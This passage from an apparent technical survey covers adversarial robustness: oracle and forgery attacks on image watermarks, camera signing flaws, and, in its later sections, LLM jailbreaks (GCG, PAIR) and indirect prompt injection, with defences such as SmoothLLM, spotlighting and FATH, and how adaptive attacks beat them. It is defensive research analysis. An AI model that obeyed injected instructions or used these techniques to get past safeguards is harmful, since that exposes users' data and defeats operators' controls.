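$$\min_t\ d(t)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(\tilde x+t)\neq f(\tilde x)\ \text{ and }\ g(\tilde x+t)=+1$$

Watermark estimation is the greater danger here. An attacker who can submit images and see whether the detector rejects them can damage an accepted photograph little by little until it is rejected, then undo the last change. The image now has exactly as many wrong bits as the detector allows. Next, the attacker moves one low-frequency coefficient in an undamaged block by one step. If the detector rejects the image, the watermark depends on that coefficient. If not, it probably doesn't. Trying all 16 frequencies in 3,072 blocks takes about 49,000 queries, plus a few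 more per block to identify the references. The attacker can then perturb the remaining eleven low frequencies in each block without changing any watermark bits.

This works only if the attacker can query the detector many times while the key stays the same. They may be unable to do that inside a factory, and an operator can also replace the key. Sun and Yang did not consider an attacker who learns from rejections.

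In *Forgotten Siblings*, a later version of their paper, Quiring, Arp and Rieck tested a substitute model against a real watermark. The watermark, Broken Arrows, came from a public code-breaking contest and hides one of 30 patterns in a secret 256-dimensional space. They trained a small neural network to imitate the detector, using 40,000 images, half of them marked with the same key. They then used the network's gradients to alter 250 marked images and checked the results against the real detector. The attack erased the mark from all 250, with average changes of roughly three grey levels. Random noise of similar strength was much less effective. The attacker needed to know that the mark was in the high frequencies, but not how the scheme worked.

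Newer watermarks have not solved the problem. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) compares Broken Arrows with Videoseal and TrustMark, two recent systems that use neural networks to embed and read the mark. With 2,000 yes-or-no queries per image, an attacker could erase the modern marks with changes roughly a fifth as large as Broken Arrows required. With full knowledge of the detectors, including the Broken Arrows key, the changes were about a tenth as large. Gesny and Giboulot attribute this to neural detectors' vulnerability to adversarial examples. They also note that these detectors have no secret key, so anyone who obtains a detector can erase marks or copy them onto other images. On this point, Sun and Yang's choice of a fixed arithmetic rule with a key looks sound.

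### Limiting what the answers reveal

Watermark researchers have tried several defences against oracle attacks, including having the detector answer at random when an image lies close to the decision boundary, so that the attacker can't find the boundary exactly. Quiring and colleagues report that attackers can instead locate a substitute boundary, made up of the points where the detector reports a watermark with some fixed probability. As with noise on a classifier's inputs, the attacker can average out the randomness by repeating queries.

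Many attack queries do not look like real photographs, because the attacker begins by greying out pixels or moving in random directions. Quiring and colleagues therefore added a second check that measured how far each query lay from plausible variations of the marked image, such as compressed, brightened or noisy copies. If the distance was too large, the detector answered at random. On 50 small grey images, this stopped a strong oracle attack over a wide range of settings. Setting the limit too loose let the attack work again, while setting it too tight risked misjudging honest edits. The check would be less effective against the 49,000-query procedure above, since each of those images differs only slightly from an ordinary photograph.

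An operator can also check the sequence of queries. Honest users rarely submit thousands of images that are all right at the limit, so a detector that stores past queries can flag this pattern and block the sender. This works only if the attacker can't get a copy of the detector and the operator can tell when many accounts belong to one attacker.

Hiding the key with cryptography is not enough by itself. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) describes the same difficulty for watermarks in computer code, where an attacker changes one place at a time and queries the detector again after each change. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier confirm an answer without learning the key, but the attacker needs only the answer. The proposed remedy is to let only the provider run the detector and to limit the number of queries.

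*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) describes a detector for images from diffusion models whose answers reveal practically nothing about its long-term secret. The detector applies two tests, and only one of them depends on that secret. The design sets their limits far enough apart that any change strong enough to make an image fail the secret test will almost certainly make it fail the other one too. The answers are therefore practically the same as they would be without the secret test. Sun and Yang's detector lacks this protection because every answer depends on the key.

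### A watermark decoder inside the classifier

All of this works only if somebody has marked the image. In *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) used a watermark without needing marked inputs. They added a watermark decoder's output to the classifier's output, so that an attacker who follows the combined gradient ends up writing a watermark into the image.

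The decoder knows one secret message for each label. A message is a string of bits, one per pixel, and the decoder scores how closely the image's pixel values match it. To do so, it divides the brightness range into narrow intervals that stand alternately for 0 and 1. With the smaller of the two interval widths that Zhang and colleagues used, a shift of three grey levels turns a 0 into a 1. Every image is therefore close to some version of itself that contains any given message. The combined model returns

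$$M(x)=\frac{C(x)+W(x)}{|C(x)+W(x)|}$$

where $C$ is the classifier and $W$ the decoder. On ordinary images the classifier's output is much larger than the decoder's, so the predicted labels hardly change. The gradients have the opposite relation, because tiny pixel changes affect the decoder far more than the classifier. An attacker who tries to raise the score for "cat" mostly improves the match with the secret message for "cat". A separate check then flags any image that matches some message unusually well or unusually badly, or whose matches vary too much.

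Zhang and colleagues tested 18 attacks on two collections of small images. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results for attacks made without knowledge of the check. Adding the decoder lowered accuracy on clean images only from 90.1% to 90.0%.

| Attack | Fooled the combined model | Flagged by the check | Fooled the model unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 94.6% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
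| DeepFool | 99.5% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
| FGSM with momentum, many steps | 100% | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| OptMargin | 100% | 81.9% | 18.1% |

Three earlier detectors had let through between 78% and 99% of the DeepFool images. These results were measured with the check allowed to flag 5% of clean images by mistake. Reducing that rate to 0.5% raised the success of momentum FGSM to 13.7% but had little effect on most other attacks.

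OptMargin, the most successful attack in the table, tests its result at 20 noisy points around the image. Momentum combines gradients from several steps. Both kinds of averaging smooth out fine structure like the decoder's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that averaging helps some attacks avoid the traps, so they added a second, much wider interval. When the attacks could also see the label after the check tried to correct it, the most successful one fooled the system on 39.3% of CIFAR-10 images.

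The more serious weakness is that the attacker can remove the decoder. An attacker who knows $W$ can subtract its contribution to recover the classifier's own scores, and one who can see how the classifier and decoder fit together can discard the decoder. The attack then uses the gradient of $C$ alone, and nothing in it makes the resulting image match a message. Zhang and colleagues gave some attacks the gradients of the combined model but did not let them separate its parts. A real white-box attacker would not face that restriction, and they use this restricted setting as a bound on what black-box attackers can do.

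To protect the design against white-box attackers, Zhang and colleagues trained a single network to perform both tasks with shared layers, then merged the two final layers by adding their weights. Nobody has proved that this makes the parts impossible to separate, only harder, and they acknowledge that the method's security relies heavily on the parts being hard to separate. They also assume that the attacker lacks the training data, which would be enough for the attacker to train a classifier without the decoder.

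An attacker who trains a substitute model on similar data avoids the decoder. The substitute contains no secret messages, so its gradients do not lead towards them, and the check does not flag an adversarial example that transfers. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding adversarial training or another defence against transfer.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Watermarking-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, also hide a watermark in the network. They tested a range of watermarking algorithms against four attacks and report that the defence worked without lowering clean accuracy. Both designs let the operator accept a stranger's unmarked photograph, which Sun and Yang's detector would reject, but they require more to stay secret. Sun and Yang assume the attacker may have the classifier and hide only a key, which the operator can change for future images. In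 Zhang and colleagues' design, a leaked copy of the plain classifier defeats the defence, even if the operator then changes the secret messages.

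## Marking inputs at the camera or sensor

Sun and Yang's watermark protects a photograph only after somebody has embedded it, so the safest place to embed it is inside the camera. A camera can also attach a digital signature, a short code computed from the image file and a secret key. Signatures detect much smaller changes than watermarks do, but a signature no longer matches the file after legitimate software re-encodes it.

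### Signatures compared with watermarks

To sign a photograph, the camera computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes unpredictably if even one bit changes. It then combines the hash with a private key that stays in the camera to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot sign another file. A certificate from an organisation that the checker trusts links the public key to the camera.

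A signature check fails if the file changes at all, so it rejects even the Carlini-Wagner images that Sun and Yang's detector often missed. Querying the checker doesn't help an attacker because the check uses only public information, whereas querying Sun and Yang's detector can reveal parts of its key.

A camera's signature no longer matches once the image is re-encoded, because even saving a JPEG at a slightly lower quality changes most of the file. Signatures are also usually stored in the file's metadata, which, as *SynthID-Image* notes, software often strips by accident. To keep the image signed, each editing program could check the old signature, make its change and sign the result, but the operator would then have to trust every program in the chain.

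A semi-fragile watermark survives re-encoding because it tolerates some changes to the image, but an attacker can exploit that tolerance, as with Sun and Yang's scheme. JPEG compression at quality 50 typically changes pixels by several grey levels, about as much as an attack with a budget of 4/255 or 8/255. The detector therefore can't distinguish an attack from compression by the size of the change, and works only if adversarial perturbations damage the mark more than compression does.

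Re-encoding is not a problem when one operator controls the whole path, such as from a vehicle's camera to its computer. The two devices can share a secret key and use a message authentication code, which detects changes as a signature does but takes less computation. At 500 MB per second, which ordinary processors can reach, computing the code for a 3 MB image takes 6 milliseconds. That is fast enough for live video, unlike Sun and Yang's encoder.

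### A watermark trained to survive editing

In *FaceSigns*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2022) trained a semi-fragile watermark to survive ordinary photo editing but break when someone swaps the face. An encoder network hides 128 bits in a 256-by-256-pixel photograph, and a decoder network reads them back.

During training, one copy of each marked photograph goes through a harmless edit, such as blurring, JPEG compression or a change of contrast. In another copy, the program removes most of the watermark around the eyes, nose and lips, to imitate a face swap. If $s$ is the hidden message, and $s_b$ and $s_m$ are the decoder's readings from the harmless and the tampered copy, training minimises

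$$\|s-s_b\|_1-\|s-s_m\|_1$$

along with terms that keep the watermark invisible. The first part rewards correct bits after a harmless edit, and the second rewards wrong bits after tampering. Neekhara and colleagues left real face-swapping programs out of the training so that the watermark would not depend on any particular one.

The table shows the percentage of bits that the decoder read correctly, where guessing would give 50%. "Aden" is an Instagram filter. SimSwap and FSFT swap faces with neural networks, while FaceSwap uses older graphics methods.

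| Watermark | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 50 | Aden | SimSwap | FSFT | FaceSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceSigns | 99.5 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 64.9 | 52.2 | 31.8 |
| FaceSigns, trained on harmless edits only | 99.7 | 97.3 | 99.5 | 97.3 | 89.8 | 69.0 |
| FaceSigns, trained without any edits | 50.5 | 50.1 | 98.4 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 51.4 |
| StegaStamp, a robust neural watermark | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 97.4 |
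| Older semi-fragile DCT watermark | 56.7 | 55.0 | 95.0 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 88.6 |

The training set needed both harmless edits and simulated tampering. Compression destroyed the watermark if the harmless edits were left out, and without the simulated tampering it survived most face swaps. With both included, a harmlessly edited photograph had more correct watermark bits than a face-swapped one in 99.6% of random pairings. The older DCT watermark did worst on one comparison, since its bits were easier to read after a FaceSwap forgery than after mild compression.

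Neekhara and colleagues tested FaceSigns on face swaps, not on small adversarial perturbations, and there are reasons to doubt that it would detect such perturbations. It is trained to tolerate mild changes across the whole image, and the tampering simulated in training is confined to parts of the face. The decoder is also an ordinary neural network, so an attacker with a copy of it can read the 128 bits from a marked photograph, then search for a perturbation that changes the classifier's label but not the decoded bits. Neekhara and colleagues suggest encrypting the message, but this attacker doesn't need to decrypt the bits to preserve them.

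They also suggest keeping the decoder on a secure server that returns only "authentic" or "manipulated", and argue that these results would be useless for an attack. That is reasonable if the attacker starts with an unmarked image. If the server requires 90% of the bits to match, for example, a random reading passes less than once in 10<sup>22</sup> attempts, so every result is "manipulated" and the attacker learns nothing. But an attacker who starts with a marked photograph already has an image that passes, and can query the server much as they could query Sun and Yang's detector.

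Nadimpalli and Rattani (2024), in *Social Media Authentication and Combating Deepfakes using Semi-fragile Invisible Image Watermarking*, criticise FaceSigns because an attacker can remove its watermark with an adversarial perturbation. They trained a 64-bit watermark to resist removal, and report that it withstands several attacks, including FGSM and Carlini-Wagner. This resistance may make the watermark less suitable for checking images before they reach a classifier. As with Sun and Yang's scheme, an attacker gains little by removing the mark. A mark that survives perturbations aimed at its own decoder will probably survive those aimed at a classifier too, and the check will then accept the adversarial image.

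### Forging a mark of trust

Forgery is a more serious threat than removal when operators rely on a mark to show that an image is safe to classify. An attacker who can forge the mark can attach it to any image, however large the perturbation. With labels on AI-generated images, the main worry is that someone will remove the label and pass the image off as a photograph.

Neekhara and colleagues tested the simplest forgery. They subtracted the original from each of 100 marked photographs to isolate the watermark, then added it to a different photograph. The decoder read only 17.6% of the bits correctly, which they describe as worse than random, so the forgeries would have failed. Random guessing would get about half the bits right, so accuracy this low means the copied watermark still carried the message, mostly inverted.

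Copying works much better on some other neural watermarks. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, forged a user's mark from a single marked image, without the unmarked original. Their attacker filters the image to remove the watermark, subtracts the result from the marked image, and adds the difference to another picture, several times if necessary. An attacker who has several images carrying the same message can average the differences, which cancels out the picture content and makes the forgery look cleaner.

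Zhang and colleagues found that training a watermark to be robust made it easier to forge, both with ordinary robust training and with a version of randomised smoothing adapted to watermarks. A decoder that has learned to recover a message despite noise can also recover it from a rough copy of the watermark. The researchers' remedy adds a training term that penalises any trace of the message in the difference between the marked and original images.

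They also recovered the secret message by using a service that embeds messages on request. For each bit, the attacker has the service embed two messages that differ only in that bit, and keeps the one whose watermark looks more like the victim's. Recovering a 128-bit message takes fewer than 256 requests. This attack would not work on a camera that chooses its own messages, but an attacker could still copy the watermark if the camera put the same message in every photograph. Deriving the message from the image and a secret key would tie the message to the image, though Zhang and colleagues note that the checker would then need the original image.

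Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, show that hiding part of the decoder would not make up for the missing secret key in recent neural watermarks. In the systems they studied, the decoder turns an image into a list of $L$ numbers $\mathbf z$, and its last layer converts these into message bits with weights $\mathbf W$ and constants $\mathbf b$. Even if that layer is secret, an attacker can embed $L+1$ known messages $\mathbf c$ in $L+1$ images, compute $\mathbf z$ for each, and solve

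$$\mathbf W\mathbf z+\mathbf b=\mathbf c$$

Each bit has $L$ unknown weights and one unknown constant, so $L+1$ images are enough. The attacker can then read another user's message and embed it in any number of images.

Gesny and Giboulot's alternative uses a secret matrix to decide where in $\mathbf z$ the message goes, so that an attacker who observes marked images can't easily work out the key. It also holds up to 656 bits, compared with 256 for the best earlier system of the same architecture. But an attacker who has the decoder can still use an adversarial perturbation to copy all of $\mathbf z$ from a marked image to an unmarked one. Gesny and Giboulot treat this as a separate problem and leave it unsolved.

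### Signed capture in cameras

Digital signatures have no comparable forgery problem as long as the private key stays secret, and camera makers have begun to use them. Most follow the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard for signed records of how a photograph was taken and edited.

Nikon (2025) describes how its Z6III camera signs images. The photographer requests a digital certificate through the company's cloud service and loads it onto the camera, which then adds a signature and information about the equipment to each image file. Compatible editing software adds its own entry to this record when the photographer edits the image. This preserves the image's history through re-encoding, but only if every program used supports the standard. Even Nikon's in-camera editing does not add provenance information.

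In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. It works with the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II, and includes trusted timestamps and a way to verify an image's history. The Phoblographer reports that Leica signs images with a dedicated chip, while most other makers use firmware, and that Sony requires photographers to buy a licence.

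The intended users of these systems are journalists and photographers, whose needs differ from those of a classifier's operator. A newsroom knows its photographers and wants to show that nobody has altered their work. A service that accepts images from any C2PA camera is open to anyone who buys one, including attackers. An operator with its own cameras can avoid this by accepting only those cameras' certificates.

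### The Nikon Z6III flaw

Nikon released the signing feature on August 27, 2025, and it failed within days because of the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new exposure with an existing raw file (the unprocessed sensor data) from the memory card. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack took a picture with a Z6III that had no certificate, then moved the memory card to one that did. The second camera used the file in a multiple exposure and signed the result as its own photograph.

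On September 5, Nikon confirmed a problem and suspended the service, according to a notice quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Horshack then converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane to Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed that too. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) calls the result a 1:1 digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. An attacker could probably have got an adversarial example signed in the same way, if its perturbation survived the camera's processing.

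Horshack obtained a valid signature without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. The signature proved only that the camera's software had signed the file, not that the image had come through the lens. Any signing camera has this weakness if its firmware lets outside data reach the signing step. Nikon had faced a related problem with an earlier product, its Image Authentication Software. The Digital Picture's *Nikon Posts Image Authentication Software Service Advisory* reproduces a warning about reports that the software could certify altered images as unchanged.

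Withdrawing trust also proved difficult. Suspending the service stopped new cameras from getting certificates, but cameras that already had one could keep signing until they next connected to Nikon's cloud. Later in September, Nikon told registered users in an email quoted by PetaPixel that it would invalidate every certificate issued so far, and that the credentials on their existing images "cannot be used as proof of provenance", so honest photographers lost their proof too.

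Even then, the available checking tools kept accepting the images, because they did not check for revoked certificates by default. With that check switched on, the tools rejected Horshack's images. An operator who relies on signed inputs therefore needs an up-to-date list of revoked certificates and a plan for when a whole camera model is suddenly no longer trusted.

### What happens in front of the lens

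A camera without such flaws would still sign whatever its lens recorded. If somebody puts stickers on a road sign to make a classifier misread it, the photograph has a valid signature and an intact watermark, because nobody has changed the image since capture. Photographs of the plastic turtle that a classifier mistook for a rifle would also have passed both checks. Only the classifier, or another sensor viewing the same scene, can deal with such an attack.

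An attacker can also display or print a digital image and photograph it with a trusted camera. Fan, Agarwal and Farid, in *Rebroadcast Attacks*, point out that this is easy and produces a file with all the properties of a camera original. They trained a neural network to recognise such copies, using 14,500 original images and 14,500 that had been rephotographed, scanned or captured from a screen. The network flagged 98.5% of the 64-by-64-pixel blocks taken from copies.

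They then attacked their own detector by following its gradient. Changes of about one grey level per pixel reduced the detection rate from 98.5% to 0.005%. Retraining the detector on the attacked images helped it detect those images but not the next attack, and this held for six rounds. When the attacker had to fool all the earlier detectors at once, the typical change grew to ten grey levels by the third round, which people might notice. But an attack with smaller steps kept the typical change below two grey levels even after six rounds.

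These attacks altered the file after the copying. If a trusted camera signs the photograph of the screen at capture, any later change breaks the signature, so the attacker has to put the perturbation in the picture on the screen, and it has to survive being displayed and photographed. The turtle shows that perturbations can survive a camera, but fooling a classifier and a copy detector together this way would be harder. Fan and colleagues did not test this combination, and their attack also assumed full knowledge of the detector.

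### Strengthening an image before release

When a signature or watermark reveals tampering, the operator can only reject the image. A preemptive defence instead changes the image before release so that later tampering has less effect. In the linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, the example image scored +2, and an attack that shifted every pixel by 0.01 lowered the score to −3. If the owner first shifts every pixel by 0.01 in the opposite direction, the score rises to +7. The same attack then lowers it only to +2, so the label stays correct.

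*Towards Efficient Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) does this for deep networks with a method called Fast Preemption. One network, chosen for its accuracy, labels the image, and a second, adversarially trained network provides the gradients. The method takes one step that directly lowers the loss for that label, then two steps that each simulate an attack and move the image the opposite way. The first step works quickly but fits the image too closely to the second network. The other two make the protection carry over to classifiers the owner has never seen.

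The table gives results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and an adversarially trained Swin-L classifier. The attack was AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, and the times are for an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. Bi-Level is an earlier preemptive defence.

| Defence added to Swin-L | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.0% | 67.0% |
| Bi-Level | 43 s | 93.6% | 71.5% |
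| DiffPure | 1.2 s | 88.8% | 73.7% |
| Fast Preemption | 1.3 s | 95.1% | 77.1% |
| Fast Preemption and DiffPure | 2.5 s | 93.3% | 82.9% |

Fast Preemption improved accuracy under attack by ten points without lowering clean accuracy. The two rows with DiffPure are probably too favourable, since stronger attacks than AutoAttack have reduced DiffPure's robustness considerably. Clean accuracy rose because the method pushes each image towards the label the first network gives it, which is often right where Swin-L is wrong. But the method also reinforces the first network's mistakes. In a slower version tested on CIFAR-10, replacing a 95.9% accurate labelling network with an 89.1% accurate one lowered the final clean accuracy from 95.4% to 91.9%.

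An attacker who knows the settings can largely undo the protection. Applying the defence a second time changes the image in nearly the same way as the first time, so the attacker can compute that change and subtract it. To test this on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues deliberately used a poor labelling network, so that the protection lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 91.3%. Reversing it with the same settings restored accuracy to 93.4%, while reversing it with a different gradient network gave 90.6%.

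Wang and colleagues consider the successful reversal impractical because each user can choose different networks. But owners are likely to choose from a few public adversarially trained networks, and an attacker could try them all. Reversing the protection and then attacking can take twice the perturbation budget, measured from the released image. For the ImageNet photographs, that would be 8/255, which many other tests already allow.

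The running time is acceptable for a photographer about to publish a picture, but too long for a vehicle, since a car at 100 km/h travels 36 metres in 1.3 seconds. Few cars carry a data-centre graphics card either. Like a watermark, the protection has to be applied before the attacker gets the image. It leaves no mark, so a service can't check whether an image has been protected, and an attacker who uploads their own photograph can leave the protection out.

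## Random edits and source marks for text sent to language models

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly without anyone noticing, but the smallest edit to text changes a whole character. Attackers of language models seldom need to hide their changes, though, because they can usually write the text themselves. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something it was trained to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else, such as an email that tells the recipient's AI assistant to forward private files. Researchers have used random edits mainly against jailbreaks, and source marks mainly against prompt injection.

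### Editing copies of a prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomised smoothing to prompts. Their main target was GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of odd-looking characters to the end of a harmful request. GCG fits this suffix so closely to the model that changing a few characters usually ruins it. SmoothLLM works in four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and change a small percentage of the characters in each at random.
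2. Run the language model on every copy.
3. Use a separate judge to label each response as harmful or harmless, and take the majority.
4. Return one of the responses that agree with the majority.

The main tests used up to ten copies. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of prompts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, two open models from 2023. When SmoothLLM used more than six copies and replaced characters at random, GCG succeeded on fewer than 1% against either model. On Vicuna and GPT-4, SmoothLLM also halved the success of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language.

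Ten copies require ten responses. The time per prompt on Vicuna rose only from about 3.5 seconds with two copies to 4.2 with ten, probably because the graphics card processed the copies together, but the operator still needs the computing power for all ten. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. But the attacker runs those queries only once per suffix, while the operator must process extra copies of every request, including harmless ones.

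The edits also make ordinary requests harder for the model to understand. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5% of characters changed lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. A variant avoided the loss on another benchmark by returning the response to the original prompt unless every edited copy produced a harmful response. Robey and colleagues report that this variant was about as robust, but the rule as they describe it should fail. If the edits disable an attack, the copies produce harmless responses, and the defence then returns the response to the original prompt, which still contains the attack.

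### What the guarantee assumes

Unlike Cohen and colleagues' certified radius, SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for some attacks. They must be "$k$-unstable", meaning that they fail exactly when at least $k$ characters of the suffix have changed. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that one edited copy produces a harmless response, and $X$ the number of copies that do. SmoothLLM returns a harmless response if at least half of the copies are harmless, which has probability

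$$\mathbb P\big(X\ge N/2\big),\qquad X\sim\mathrm{Binomial}(N,\alpha)$$

In the tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt replaces 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If eight changes disable the attack, one copy is harmless about 78% of the time, and SmoothLLM returns a harmless response about 99% of the time with ten copies. (The paper's formula for $\alpha$ contains a counting error, so the 78% comes from the standard formula for sampling without replacement.)

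However, voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If an attack survives the edits in 80% of copies, a vote over ten copies gives a harmless result only 3% of the time.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption rarely holds in practice. On Llama 2, GCG's success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters. Their fitted curve for one type of edit starts at 21%, is still 9.7% after ten changes and levels off near 4%. They therefore assume only that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ characters have changed. In their example, with $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $k=6$, ten copies are typically enough for a 95% chance of a harmless response.

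The operator has to estimate $\varepsilon$ from known attacks, and averaging over many suffixes can overstate the defence's success rate. Suppose one suffix in twenty survives any amount of editing and the other nineteen always fail. With the average of $\alpha=0.95$ and ten copies, the formula gives a success rate above 99.99%, but the defence would stop only 95% of these attacks however many copies it made. The attacker could keep using the suffix that works.

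### Attacks in ordinary language

A jailbreak written as a fictional scene has no fragile suffix for random character edits to break, and its meaning survives a few typing errors. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) therefore replaces those edits with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries. These rewrites damage ordinary requests less than character edits do, but a harmful request remains harmful when it is paraphrased accurately.

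Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested both methods on six open-weight models using fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and changed 10% of the characters in each copy. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 62.5 |
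| Phi-4 | 24.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all six | 13.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 |

The choice of model mattered far more than the defence. Granite's improvement under SmoothLLM was not statistically significant, and Phi-4's decline may partly be chance, since it was the largest change in 30 comparisons. Nobody had designed these prompts to beat either defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

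Robey and colleagues tested an adaptive version of GCG, built against an approximation of SmoothLLM, and found it no stronger than ordinary GCG. But *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) reports that an adaptive PAIR attack succeeded against SmoothLLM between 8% and 60% of the time in four tests. Results from an adaptive attack that still depends on a fragile suffix are therefore a poor guide to how well a fluent attack such as PAIR can work.

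### Marking untrusted documents

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of text. The application that assembles this sequence knows where each part came from, but the model has to infer it from the wording. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, pass this knowledge to the model by marking the untrusted text in one of three ways:

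- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the document.
- Datamarking repeats a symbol throughout it, for example in place of every space.
- Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which capable models can read.

In spotlighting, the operator explains the mark in the model's instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Unlike Sun and Yang's image watermark, spotlighting also works on input from strangers, because the application can mark an email when it arrives.

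Hines and colleagues tested 1,000 synthetic documents containing a simple attack that told the model to respond with only a particular keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents, delimiting roughly halved the attack's success rate from about 60%. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. In a question-answering task, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not lower performance on four ordinary benchmarks. Encoding lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's performance substantially but had little effect on GPT-4 in most tasks.

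Hines and colleagues advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the symbols can fake the end of the document and present the text that follows as trusted instructions. They suggest choosing a new random marker for every request and inserting it at random positions. A marker of five symbols drawn from a set of 30 has 24.3 million possible values, so an attacker is unlikely to guess it.

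A secret marker prevents forgery, but the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. In Sun and Yang's scheme, a separate detector rejects a damaged image before it reaches the classifier. Spotlighting has no such filter, so the hostile text reaches the model, which must process the instruction well enough to summarise the document without following it.

It is also unclear how much of spotlighting's effect is due to marking the text's source. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that Google tested on emails, which inserted a special token after every eight characters of the sender, subject and body. It worked mainly by changing how the model split the attacker's key phrases into tokens, the short units of text it processes. This is closer to SmoothLLM's random edits than to a label of origin. The researchers expected this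 version to work poorly against attacks in some languages.

### Authentication tags for instructions

*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) adds a check outside the model. For each request, the application uses a secret key to generate new tags, one for the user's instruction and another for outside text. It tells the model to answer every instruction it finds, placing the answer to the user under an "authorised" tag and any other answers under a different one. A simple program then returns only the text under the authorised tag.

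The table shows results for three types of injected task, with 100 examples of each. GPT-3.5 rated the quality of answers when there was no attack. The "known attack" combines several published techniques, and is also the adaptive attack where there is no defence to adapt to.

| Model and defence | Answer quality (1 to 10) | Success of known attack | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
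| Llama 3, none | 8.31 | 60–98% | 60–98% |
| Llama 3, FATH | 6.73 | 0–4% | 26–34% |
| GPT-3.5, none | 7.94 | 61–84% | 61–84% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH | 6.91 | 0% | 0% |

The outside program checks only the tag, and the model still produces the answer that goes under it. An attacker can therefore succeed without knowing the tag, by getting the model to treat the injected instruction as authorised. This never worked on GPT-3.5, but the test included only one handwritten adaptive attack.

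Wang and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on Llama 3 that averaged over five sets of tags, much as expectation over transformation averages over random transformations of an image. It never succeeded against the defended model, but it succeeded 70% of the time without the defence. They call this attack the worst case, but their handwritten attack succeeded on about 30% of examples against the same defended model, so the automated one was probably too weak.

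*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) digitally signs each part of a prompt together with a label such as "trusted" or "untrusted", which makes the labels practically impossible to forge. A gateway checks the signatures before the prompt reaches the model and rejects the prompt if any are invalid. Signing and checking take 2.24 milliseconds per request. *A2AS* (2025) proposes a similar check using hashes computed from each prompt's content and origin.

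In Peh's tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple injections succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without the defence and in none of 300 with it. The signatures cannot explain this improvement, because the gateway passes a correctly signed "untrusted" segment to the model with the attack still in it. The defended prompts also contained rules against obeying untrusted text, and Peh did not test those rules without the signed labels. The experiment included no adaptive attack on the model.

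### Adaptive attacks on marked text

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents use tools and read untrusted data. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that used feedback from earlier attempts succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a contest of over 500 people found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, a defence called prompt sandwiching, also failed more than 95% of the time under the automated search.

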